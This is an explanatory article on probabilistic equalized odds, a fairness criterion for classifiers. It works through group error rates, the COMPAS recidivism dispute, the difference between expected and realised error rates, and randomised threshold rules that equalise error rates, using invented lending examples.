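# Probabilistic equalized odds: equal error rates through randomised decisions

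## Classifiers, group error rates and equalized odds

Probabilistic equalized odds is a fairness requirement for algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or hold a defendant in jail before trial. Such algorithms make two kinds of mistake. A lending algorithm, for example, rejects some people who would have repaid and approves some who go on to default. Equalized odds requires the rate of each kind of mistake to be the same across protected groups, such as races. The probabilistic version requires these rates to be equal on average, so a decision rule can settle some cases by a weighted random draw.

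A rule without any randomness often cannot give two groups the same error rates unless it becomes useless, for instance by refusing everybody. People disagree about whether it is acceptable to solve this problem with a lottery.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equalized odds and gave it its standard definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. According to the textbook chapter *Classification*, researchers studying bias in educational tests had already worked out similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists rediscovered them decades later.

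### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a rule that guesses an unknown fact about a case from what a decision maker can observe. For example, a lender can't yet observe whether an applicant will repay, so it guesses from income, credit history and the like. X usually denotes these observed features, Y the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and Ŷ, pronounced "Y-hat", the guess. In lending, the guess is also the decision, so Ŷ = 1 means the applicant gets the loan.

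Most classifiers first reduce the features to a single score, which ideally estimates the probability that Y is 1, and then approve everyone whose score is above a threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do equal harm, the best rule is the one with the fewest mistakes, which approves whenever repayment is more likely than not. For lenders, a wrong approval usually does more harm, because one default can cancel out the interest from many good loans. In their study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues modelled a lender who profits only from applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and who therefore sets a threshold well above one half.

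A rule of this kind is a fixed classifier, which always gives the same input the same decision. A randomised classifier gives each input a probability of a positive decision and then draws the decision using that probability.

The letter A stands for the protected attribute, the characteristic on which discrimination is a concern. United States law recognises race, sex, religion and disability status, among others. Deleting the attribute from the data does little to prevent discrimination, because other features carry the same information. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which once had a small correlation with being female. One such correlation is too weak to reveal a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can reveal it. A model that never receives an applicant's sex may therefore still treat men and women differently, and the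 natural check is to compare its results for the two groups.

Any such comparison has to account for the base rate, the share of a group for whom Y is 1. If 600 of a group's 1,000 applicants would repay, its base rate is 60%. Base rates often differ between groups, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

### Two kinds of error

The obvious measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of guesses that turn out right. It can mislead badly. A rule that predicts, for every person, no fatal traffic accident next year will have high accuracy and no value at all. Accuracy also hides who bears the mistakes, so analysts split the cases by their true outcome and count within each part:

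- The true positive rate is the share of actual positives who receive a positive decision. In lending, these are the people who would repay and who get the loan.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives who receive a positive decision. In lending, these are the people who would default and who get the loan anyway.

The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. If 80% of repayers get a loan, the other 20% are false negatives. The true positive rate is calculated only among repayers, so two groups can have the same true positive rate even if one has far more repayers than the other.

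"Positive" means only that Y or Ŷ equals 1, which often causes confusion. In lending, the positive decision is the one the applicant wants, so the person with a grievance is the false negative, a good borrower whom the bank refused. In criminal justice, a positive is by convention a prediction of reoffending, so the person with a grievance is the false positive, someone who was predicted to reoffend but did not.

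When a lender lowers the score threshold for approval, more repayers get loans but so do more defaulters, so the true and false positive rates both rise. Each threshold gives one point on a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. As the threshold moves from strictest to laxest, these points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from the bottom left corner, where nobody is approved, to the top right, where everybody is. Random guessing gives the straight diagonal between these corners. The better the score, the further the curve bows towards the top left, where every repayer and no defaulter gets a loan.

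Separate curves for each group show whether a score works equally well for all of them. Hardt and colleagues drew such curves from a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The curve for white borrowers was the best. They stress that a lower curve means the score is worse at telling who in the group will default, not that the group defaults more often. As a result, among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify at a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans.

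### The COMPAS dispute

Group error rates became a public controversy in 2016 because of COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores, matched them with later arrests and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports the results for 7,214 defendants. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of black defendants had received a higher-risk score, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants had received a low score, against 47.7% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that similar shares of the black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk went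 on to reoffend (63% and 59%, by ProPublica's own count). The company and other critics also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, but according to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* the gap in false positives was even starker when only high scores counted as predictions of reoffending. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), also disputed ProPublica's conclusion, though they said they were not defending COMPAS. They found that 73% of white and 75% of black defendants in the high-risk category were rearrested, and saw no sign of bias in this. Both sides' arithmetic was correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the base rate of reoffending in the data at 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, and proved that when base rates differ, a tool whose positive predictions are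 equally reliable in both groups must have unequal error rates. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year data.

The two sides disagreed about whether to assess the tool from the judge's perspective or the defendant's. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is what Northpointe's measure describes. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to label him a future criminal, which is the false positive rate. Equalized odds requires this rate to be the same across groups, along with the corresponding error rate for people who do reoffend.

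### The definition

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds in one line: the prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A are independent, conditional on the true outcome Y. In plainer words, once it is settled whether a person would in fact repay, knowing the person's group tells nothing further about whether the loan comes through. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, 0 and 1, the condition amounts to two equations:

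Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first equation requires equal true positive rates, and the second requires equal false positive rates. All groups, whether there are two or more, must therefore sit at the same point on the ROC plot. Other names for this condition include "separation" and "avoiding disparate mistreatment".

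Equalized odds is easily confused with three related requirements. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group, whatever the true outcomes are. Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, so the rates for defaulters may differ. Calibration applies to predicted probabilities and means that, among the people in a group who receive probability p, a share p are positive. It generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ between groups.

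A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. If Ŷ equals Y for every person, then every repayer gets a loan and no defaulter does, so each group has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, whatever the base rates. Hardt and colleagues wanted this property, and one of their objections to demographic parity is that it lacks it. Suppose that 60% of one group would repay and 40% of another. A lender with perfect predictions would approve 60% and 40%, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds allows approval rates to differ because repayment rates differ, but not because the model predicts repayment more accurately for one group.

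A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, but so do some useless ones. A lender who refuses everyone has true and false positive rates of 0% in every group, and one who approves everyone has rates of 100%. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy with a model that is useful but imperfect.

The definition also has a limitation, which Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. It depends only on how group, outcome and decision occur together. An auditor can therefore apply it without seeing inside the model, which is useful when the model is a trade secret, but cannot use it to learn why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases to show this. In the first, the score uses something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which is relevant to repayment only as a stand-in for the group. In the second, the score uses wealth, which is itself relevant to repayment and happens to be unevenly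 spread between the groups. Most people would judge the two cases quite differently, but group, outcome and score can have exactly the same joint distribution in both, and then no test of this type can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore offer equalized odds as a way to find problems that need a closer look, not as proof that a model is fair or unfair.

Errors in Y also affect equalized odds. ProPublica could not observe reoffending itself, so it counted new arrests. A gap in error rates measured this way is informative only to the extent that arrests reflect reoffending.

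### A lending example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a bank has 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The arithmetic requires the true outcome of every application, so all outcomes are assumed to be known, including those of applications the bank refuses based on its model.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
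| Repayers approved | 480 (80%) | 280 (70%) |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 (20%) | 180 (30%) |
| Correct decisions | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |

The model is correct when it approves a repayer or refuses a defaulter. It approves 480 repayers and refuses 320 defaulters in group A, and approves 280 repayers and refuses 420 defaulters in group B. In total, it gets 1,500 of 2,000 cases right, an accuracy of 75%.

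The model violates both conditions of equalized odds. Its true positive rate is 80% in A and 70% in B, and its false positive rate is 20% in A and 30% in B. Raw counts would hide the difference in true positive rates, because the model refuses 120 good borrowers in each group. But A has 600 good borrowers and B has only 400, so the model refuses 20% of good borrowers in A and 30% in B.

With COMPAS, black defendants had more false positives and fewer false negatives, the pattern one would see if the tool had a lower threshold for calling them dangerous. The bank's model, by contrast, is worse at telling B's repayers from B's defaulters, so it approves too few of the repayers and too many of the defaulters. If the model works from a score, lowering the threshold for B would approve more repayers but could not reject any more defaulters, and raising it would do the reverse. Moving B's threshold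 can therefore close only one of the two gaps, while random draws can close both.

Closing both gaps would not require more loans for group B either. If the model had the same error rates for group B as it now has for group A, it would approve 320 of B's repayers and 120 of its defaulters. That makes 440 loans, 20 fewer than B gets today, but 40 more would go to people who repay.

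## What equality in expectation means

The bank's model in the lending example is a fixed classifier. It refuses 120 of group A's 600 repayers, and it would refuse the same 120 people if the bank ran the same applications through it again. A rule that decides some cases at random might refuse 113 of them on one run and 127 on the next. We therefore have to define such a rule's error rate before we can say whether it is equal across groups.

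### Generalized error rates

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, extended the usual error rates to classifiers that output a probability instead of a yes or no. Write h(x) for the output, a number between 0 and 1, that the classifier gives to a person with features x. Within each group, they define:

generalized false positive rate = E[h(x) | y = 0]

generalized false negative rate = E[1 − h(x) | y = 1]

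E stands for the average over the group's members. The generalized false positive rate is therefore the average output among people who are actually negative. If three applicants would default and the classifier gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the rate is 0.3. The generalized false negative rate is the average amount by which the output falls short of 1 among people who are actually positive. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, both definitions reduce to the ordinary rates, because the average of zeros and ones is the share of ones.

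Probabilistic equalized odds, Definition 2 in the same paper, requires both generalized rates to be the same in the two groups. The groups may share one classifier or have one each.

Pleiss and colleagues' main example is again COMPAS. Stated without a cut-off, ProPublica's complaint is about a gap in generalized false positive rates, meaning that among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants had higher average risk estimates than white defendants.

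Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) had described the same two conditions a year earlier in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They called them "balance for the negative class" and "balance for the positive class", and presented them as generalizations of equal false positive and false negative rates. They also warned against confusing balance with equal average scores across whole groups, which is a version of demographic parity. Balance compares repayers only with repayers and defaulters only with defaulters, so a group with more repayers may still have a higher average score.

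### Forecasts, draws and outcomes

A number such as h(x) = 0.7 can be a forecast, meaning that the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. It can also be an instruction, meaning that the bank should approve the applicant with probability 0.7. The definition fits both, and so a claim that a classifier "satisfies equalized odds in expectation" can mean any of the following:

- **Equal average scores.** Repayers have the same average score in every group, and so do defaulters. Nobody has made a decision yet.
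- **Equal expected rates.** The bank draws each decision with its stated probability, and the error rates are equal when averaged over all the ways the draws could fall.
- **Equal realised rates.** In one particular batch, after the draws, the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters got loans in every group.

If the bank approves each applicant with probability h(x), equal average scores guarantee equal expected rates. The expected number of approvals among a group's defaulters is the sum of their approval probabilities, so the expected false positive rate is the average of those probabilities. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) defines the rates of a randomised classifier in this way, weighting each possible decision by its probability.

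Lenders normally approve applicants whose forecast probability of repayment is above a threshold, and under that rule equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates. They do guarantee equal expected error rates if a bank approves each applicant at random, with probability equal to the forecast. But that bank would turn away one in ten of the applicants who are 90% likely to repay, and would lend to one in ten of those who are 90% likely to default.

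### Equal averages with unequal decisions

Two invented groups show how badly the guarantee can fail.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of actual negatives | all 0.4 | half 0.1, half 0.7 |
| Scores of actual positives | all 0.6 | half 0.3, half 0.9 |
| Generalized false positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| Generalized false negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
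| True positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

The average scores match exactly, so the classifier satisfies probabilistic equalized odds. But at a threshold of 0.5, it makes no mistakes in group 1, while in group 2 it approves half of the positives and half of the negatives, which is no better than tossing a coin. A shared threshold gives the two groups the same error rates only if it approves everybody or nobody.

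If the decision maker instead drew each decision with probability h(x), both groups would have an expected true positive rate of 60% and an expected false positive rate of 40%. However, the decision maker would give up the perfect separation in group 1.

Cotter and colleagues give a more extreme case with a single group. Suppose a randomised classifier gives everybody a 0.51 chance of a positive decision, so it refuses 49% of people. If it is replaced with a rule that approves everyone whose chance exceeds one half, nobody is refused. Cotter and colleagues prove that this thresholding can shift an error rate by at most the average, over the people the rate covers, of the smaller of h(x) and 1 − h(x). The shift is therefore small when nearly all outputs are close to 0 or 1. It reaches its maximum in group 1 above, where the smaller value is 0.4 for every negative and the false positive rate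 falls from 40% to zero.

The scores in the table are deliberately uncalibrated to keep the arithmetic short. Everyone in group 1 with a score of 0.6 is positive, whereas calibration would require 60% of them to be. Calibrated scores can have the same problem. Take two groups in which half the people would repay. In the first, half the people score 0.3 and half score 0.7. In the second, an eighth score 0.1, three quarters score 0.5 and an eighth score 0.9. If these scores are calibrated, the average is 0.58 for repayers and 0.42 for defaulters in both groups. But a threshold of 0.6 approves 70% of repayers in the first group and 22.5% in the second, because most of the second group scores 0.5, just below the threshold.

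Conversely, a score with unequal averages can produce decisions with equal error rates. Suppose all repayers score 0.9, while defaulters score 0.1 in one group and 0.4 in the other. The generalized false positive rates are 10% and 40%, but a threshold of 0.5 separates repayers from defaulters perfectly in both groups. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated and the decisions made from it at a given cut-off to have equal error rates. With COMPAS data, they found scores that met both conditions, although no single output can generally do so when base rates differ. Showing that a score is fair therefore doesn't show that the decisions based on it are fair, or vice versa.

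### A stronger condition on scores

A stricter requirement ensures that any threshold gives every group the same true and false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues say that a score satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of group given the true outcome. The whole distribution of scores has to match, not only the average. Every group must have the same share of repayers below 0.3, the same share below 0.4, and so on, and likewise for defaulters. The groups' ROC curves then coincide, with each threshold at the same point on all of them. The groups in the table fail this test, since the negatives all score 0.4 in one group and never do in the other.

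Matching distributions have matching averages, so the strict condition implies probabilistic equalized odds, but the example shows that the reverse does not hold. The terminology makes the two conditions easy to confuse. For instance, the 2022 text of *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* defines "equal false positive rates" for a scoring rule as full independence of the score from group among negatives, which is the strict condition, while Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions concern only averages. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, adds to the risk of confusion with a function for the generalized false positive rate that sums predicted probabilities "instead of the hard predictions". A bank that thresholds its scores could get identical results from this function for two groups and still wrongly approve far more people in one of them.

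For yes-or-no decisions, equal expected rates are equivalent to the original definition of equalized odds, which requires decisions to be independent of group given the outcome. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 has a distribution determined by its average, so if two groups have the same average for a given outcome, they also have the same distribution. This holds whether the decision is randomised or fixed.

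### Expected rates and realised rates

Groups with equal expected rates can still have different actual rates. Suppose the bank approves each of 600 repayers with probability 0.7, using a separate random draw for each. The expected number of approvals is 420, but the actual number will usually be higher or lower. The standard deviation of the actual true positive rate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 600, or about 1.9 percentage points, so the rate will lie within about 3.7 points of 70% in 95% of batches. With only 60 repayers, the range is about 11.6 points either way, and a rate of 60% or 80% would be unremarkable. The range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so small groups have the least predictable rates.

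When two groups are compared, chance affects the realised rates of both. If the 600 repayers in group A and the 400 in group B all have a 70% chance of a loan, the realised true positive rates will differ by up to 5.8 percentage points in 95% of batches and will be exactly equal in only about one batch in ninety. A rule that gives both groups equal chances will therefore almost never meet a requirement that realised rates be exactly equal.

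These figures assume that every repayer faces a draw, which is the worst case. Each person adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of approvals, where p is that person's chance of approval. This is largest when p is one half and zero when the decision is certain. Suppose the bank always approves 360 of the 600 repayers, always refuses 120 and tosses a fair coin for the other 120. The expected true positive rate is still 70%, but the 95% range is only 1.8 points either way. Many randomised rules use a draw for only some people. For example, *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies rules that use one only for people whose score lies exactly on the threshold.

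The bank can also narrow the range by taking a pool of applicants whom the model treats alike and approving a fixed number of them at random. Suppose the pool contains the 600 repayers and 200 defaulters, and the bank approves 560 of the 800. Each applicant still has a 70% chance, but the number of repayers approved varies less, and the 95% range falls from 3.7 points to about 1.8. Some variation remains because the bank doesn't know who the repayers are. If it did, it could approve exactly 420 of them at random, and the realised rate would be 70% every time. In general, fixing the number of approvals multiplies the range by roughly the square root of the share of the pool that has the other outcome. Here defaulters make up a quarter of the pool, so the range halves. In an evenly mixed pool it would shrink by only about 30%.

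Fixing the number of winners requires the bank to gather the pool before it decides any case in it. It also means that one applicant's success slightly lowers the chances of the rest. Cotter and colleagues use a related method for classifiers that pick at random among several fixed rules. They divide each cluster of similar cases so that about the intended share goes to each rule, instead of picking a rule afresh for each case. If the classifier should use one rule 70% of the time, that rule decides about 70 of 100 similar applications. This fixes the share of cases that goes to each rule, not the number of approvals, but it removes some of the same luck.

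All of this depends on the bank making a fresh draw for each person or pool. Canetti and colleagues explicitly assume that their classifiers have no memory, so the random choices for one person are independent of those for the next. If a classifier makes its random choices once, in advance, they would analyse each possible resulting classifier separately. Suppose a bank tosses one coin to choose a model for the whole year. One model approves 80% of group A's repayers and 60% of group B's, and the other does the reverse. Both groups have an expected approval rate of 70%, but their actual rates will differ by 20 percentage points whichever model is chosen, however many people apply.

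Error rates can also be roughly equal on average without a deliberate lottery, because training a model usually involves chance. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports that when many models were trained on different samples of the COMPAS data, their error rates for the two racial groups varied widely. Individual models were unfair to one group or the other, but their average behaviour was close to fair. That average does little for defendants if a court uses just one of the models for everybody.

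Chance also affects which people apply. Canetti and colleagues point out that the probabilities in these definitions cover both the sampling of people from a group and the classifier's own draws. Even a fixed classifier with equal rates in the whole population will show some gap in a finite batch. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction is known, arguing that a large, reasonably balanced sample is enough to estimate it well. Users of the resulting methods still face the problem. In a worked example on recidivism in the documentation of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, the rates match as intended on the training data but vary slightly on the test data. The documentation attributes this to randomised predictions and a slightly different mix of people. Fairlearn also lets users fix the seed of its random number generator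 so that repeated calls give the same decisions, but this does not bring the realised rates any closer to the expected ones.

An observed gap in error rates can therefore come from unequal chances of error, from the random draws, or from the sample. This affects which of these rates an auditor should test.

### What the relaxation relaxes

For decisions, probabilistic equalized odds requires the same equality as equalized odds, so calling it a relaxation, as writers often do, is misleading. Hardt and colleagues allowed a "possibly randomized" predictor from the start, and their two equations are the same whether or not the rule uses random draws. When it does, the probabilities in the equations include the draws along with every other source of randomness.

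Allowing randomised decisions enlarges the set of rules that could satisfy the equations. It excludes no fixed classifier, because a fixed classifier is a randomised one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) therefore speak of relaxing deterministic classifiers, not of relaxing fairness.

They illustrate the gain with demographic parity, the requirement of equal approval rates. In loan terms, their example has two groups of equal size. The model cannot tell the members of the first group apart, and three quarters of them would repay. Half of the second group have an even chance of repaying, and the other half would all default. A fixed rule must approve all of the first group or none of it, so parity forces the bank to approve everybody or nobody, and either way half its decisions are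 wrong. A randomised rule can approve a random half of the first group and, in the second, the half with an even chance of repaying. Parity still holds, with approval rates of 50% in both groups, and the share of wrong decisions falls to 37.5%.

A tolerance, by contrast, does weaken the equations. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, require only that the gap between any two groups be no larger than a number the user chooses. The model in the lending example, which has a gap of 10 percentage points in each rate, would pass unchanged with a tolerance of 10 points and fail with one of 5.

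The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Kleinberg and colleagues state their approximate conditions as proportions, so a 10-point gap between false positive rates of 20% and 30% counts as 50%, while a 10-point gap between true positive rates of 80% and 70% counts as only about 14%. Anyone setting a tolerance must also specify whether it applies to expected or realised rates, since a rule with no gap in expectation can easily show a 5-point gap in a batch.

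Another way to weaken equalized odds is to drop one of its two equations. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and predictive equality requires only equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity needs no randomness when the score is finely graded, because a separate fixed threshold for each group is enough. In the lending example, the bank could meet it by lowering group B's threshold, but this would widen the gap in false positive rates. Pleiss and colleagues instead relax equalized odds by equalizing a weighted sum of the two error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

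These changes can be combined or substituted for one another. Jiang and Dobriban mix thresholds at random and also allow a tolerance. A bank unwilling to randomise its decisions might accept a small gap instead. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that where a practical setting requires a fixed classifier, the user may have to accept lower accuracy or a mild violation of the fairness requirement.

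## How a random draw makes equal error rates reachable

Suppose the bank in the lending example sees only each applicant's group and the model's yes-or-no answer. A fixed rule must give the same decision to everyone in a group who got the same answer. So for each group, it can only follow the model, reverse its answers, approve everybody or refuse everybody.

| Rule | A: defaulters approved | A: repayers approved | B: defaulters approved | B: repayers approved |
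|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Reverse the model | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Approve everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuse everybody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bank can pick a different rule for each group, which makes 16 combinations. Only two of them, approving everybody and refusing everybody, give both groups the same pair of rates.

### When a fixed rule can work

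A bank that also sees the applicants' features has more fixed rules to choose from. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, worked out when one of these rules satisfies equalized odds. Their Theorem 4 concerns a fixed classifier that uses both group and features, in a population where base rates differ and every group contains both repayers and defaulters. Such a classifier satisfies equalized odds if and only if two conditions hold:

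- Each decision, approval or refusal, goes to at least some people in every group.
- The types of people whom the classifier approves make up the same share of repayers in every group, and the same share of defaulters in every group.

Under the second condition, the sum of Pr(X = x | A = a, Y = y) over the feature values x that lead to approval in group a must be the same for every a. This must hold separately for y = 1 and y = 0.

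The proof is short. A group's true positive rate is the average chance of approval across types of people, weighted by each type's share of the group's repayers. Under a fixed classifier this chance is always 0 or 1, so the rate is the combined share of the approved types. The second condition is therefore equalized odds written as a sum. The first condition excludes rules that approve or refuse everybody. Those rules also satisfy equalized odds, so the theorem is best read as a result about rules that approve some people and refuse others.

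The theorem matters because the sums can take only certain values. Tang and Zhang illustrate this with a single yes-or-no feature, which in loan terms might be whether the applicant owns a car. In their first case, 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in one group own cars, against 20% and 70% in the other group. If the bank approves car owners in the first group and non-owners in the second, it approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both. This works only because the first group's rates of car ownership equal the second group's rates of non-ownership. In their other case, the first group's figures are 60% and 40%, and the second group's stay the same. In the first group, approving car owners now gives true and false positive rates of 60% and 40%, and approving non-owners gives 40% and 60%. In the second group, approving car owners gives 20% and 70%, and approving non-owners gives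 80% and 30%. The only fixed rules that give both groups the same rates are approving everybody and refusing everybody.

Tang and Zhang consider the second condition very restrictive, since accurate prediction doesn't make the sums agree. But the condition becomes easier to meet as the features get more detailed. With enough detail, a fixed rule can imitate a random draw by sorting similar applicants on something irrelevant, such as the last digits of an account number.

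### The achievable region

Random draws remove the lumps. Suppose the bank approves a share p of the people whom the model accepts and a share q of those whom it rejects, choosing them at random. If the model's own rates in the group are FPR and TPR, the new expected rates are:

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

The four fixed rules are the cases where p and q are each 0 or 1. For example, following the model means p = 1 and q = 0. As p and q vary between 0 and 1, the new rates fill a parallelogram on the ROC plot with corners at (0, 0), the model's point, the reversed model's point and (1, 1). Hardt and colleagues describe this region as the convex hull of the four points and prove that a rule based only on group and the model's answer can reach every point in it and no point outside it.

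Each group has its own parallelogram, and a rule can satisfy equalized odds at any point where they all overlap. They always share the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which represents random guessing. A rule that satisfies equalized odds can do better than guessing only if the parallelograms also overlap off this diagonal.

For yes-or-no predictions, Tang and Zhang's Theorem 6 shows that if the features carry some information about the outcome and the model is a non-trivial predictor, then some non-trivial randomised rule built from the model's answers satisfies equalized odds. This is because a model that carries information about repayment in a group has a point off the diagonal, so the group's parallelogram has some width on both sides of the diagonal. Any number of such parallelograms must overlap in an area around the diagonal, however thin they are.

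This guarantee has two limits. The shared area may contain only rules that barely beat guessing. Also, in the proof, "non-trivial" means informative within every group, which an accurate model may not be. In Tang and Zhang's second car example, the first group makes up 60% of the population and two thirds of its members are positive, while only a quarter of the other group are. The most accurate rule approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second, and it is right 70% of the time. But its answers reveal only the applicant's group, so both parallelograms collapse onto the diagonal, and no mixing of these answers can equalise the error rates and still beat guessing.

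The bank would have to go back to the features. In the first group, it could approve all car owners and no one else. In the second, it could approve a random 68% of people without cars and a random 28% of people with them. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, which no fixed rule could give them.

### Finding the best rule

Many rules may satisfy equalized odds, and the bank wants the one that does the least damage. Hardt and colleagues find it with a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems quickly. With two groups there are four unknowns, here pA and qA for group A and pB and qB for group B, each between 0 and 1. In the lending example, equalized odds becomes:

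0.8 pA + 0.2 qA = 0.7 pB + 0.3 qB (equal true positive rates)

0.2 pA + 0.8 qA = 0.3 pB + 0.7 qB (equal false positive rates)

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The two groups together contain 1,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters, so the bank makes the fewest mistakes when the shared true positive rate exceeds the shared false positive rate by as much as possible. In group B, the difference between the two rates is 0.4 × (pB − qB), which is largest when pB = 1 and qB = 0, meaning that the bank always follows the model. Group B therefore keeps its false positive rate of 30% and its true positive rate of 70%.

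Group A must reach the same point. Adding the two equations gives pA + qA = 1, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6 × (pA − qA) = 0.4, so pA = 5/6 and qA = 1/6. The bank approves five sixths of the group A applicants the model accepts and one sixth of those it rejects.

| Group A | Approved among those the model accepts | Approved among those the model rejects | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
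| 600 repayers | 480 × 5/6 = 400 | 120 × 1/6 = 20 | 420 (70%) |
| 400 defaulters | 80 × 5/6 ≈ 67 | 320 × 1/6 ≈ 53 | 120 (30%) |

The model accepts 560 people in group A and rejects 440. The bank reverses a random sixth of the acceptances and a random sixth of the rejections, about 167 decisions in all, of which about 133 were correct. It would get the same result by following the model for a random two thirds of group A and tossing a fair coin for the rest.

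The decisions about group B stay the same. B's parallelogram lies entirely inside A's, so a random draw can make the decisions about A as inaccurate as those about B, but it can't make the decisions about B more accurate.

The best rule also depends on what each mistake costs. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of its region, and two corners of B's parallelogram are the rules that approve or refuse everybody. The rule above wrongly refuses 300 repayers and wrongly approves 300 defaulters, while refusing everybody wrongly refuses 1,000 repayers. Refusing everybody is therefore cheaper if a wrong approval costs more than 7/3 times as much as a wrong refusal. Without the fairness requirement, the bank would still lend to group A at any ratio up to 6. In their credit score study, Hardt and colleagues modelled a lender with a ratio of about 4.6. With the model in this example,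 equalized odds would lead that lender to stop lending altogether, even though random draws make a useful rule possible.

When neither group's region contains the other's, both groups may need a draw. For example, with the error rates that ProPublica reported for COMPAS on black and white defendants, the edges of the two parallelograms cross at a false positive rate of about 38% and a true positive rate of about 62%. This is the best shared point if the two kinds of mistake matter equally. To reach it, a court that used only the labels "higher risk" and "low risk" would have to randomly choose about one in seven of the higher-risk black defendants to relabel as low risk, and about one in five of the low-risk white defendants to relabel as higher risk.

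### Scores and two thresholds

A score gives the bank more options than a yes or a no, because the bank can choose its own threshold. If each group has its own threshold, the groups can have the same error rates only where their ROC curves meet. Two curves may cross between the end points, though perhaps at a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error. With three or more groups, all the curves would have to pass through the same point, which would be a coincidence. Hardt and colleagues found that a single threshold for each group could not satisfy equalized odds across the four racial groups in their credit score data.

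They solve this by giving a group two thresholds. The bank approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. This puts the group on the straight line between two points of its ROC curve, and the probability determines where on that line. By varying the thresholds and the probability, the bank can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, call this method fixed randomisation and criticise it for giving people with nearly identical scores very different odds.

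Suppose group A's score in the lending example allows a strict threshold, which approves 45% of repayers and 5% of defaulters, and a lax one, which approves 95% of repayers and 55% of defaulters. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each group A applicant who scores between the two thresholds, it approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, which again matches group B. Half of A's applicants now get a decision without a draw, whereas all of them faced one under the rule based on yes-or-no answers.

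Other pairs of thresholds would give the same rates. In their credit score study, Hardt and colleagues choose the pair with the fewest people between its two thresholds.

The group with the lowest ROC curve usually needs no random draw. The region that all groups can reach lies under every curve, so its upper edge follows the lowest curve at each false positive rate. The best shared point is on this edge, and the group whose curve forms the edge there can reach it with one fixed threshold. The other groups need a draw to come down to it. If two curves cross at that point, neither of those two groups needs a draw. A group with the lowest curve may still need one if its curve has dents or gaps, which can arise when a score has only a few possible values. Randomly mixing two thresholds can then take the group above its own curve.

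The regions now have curved edges, so the problem is no longer a linear program. It is still easy to solve numerically because the regions are convex.
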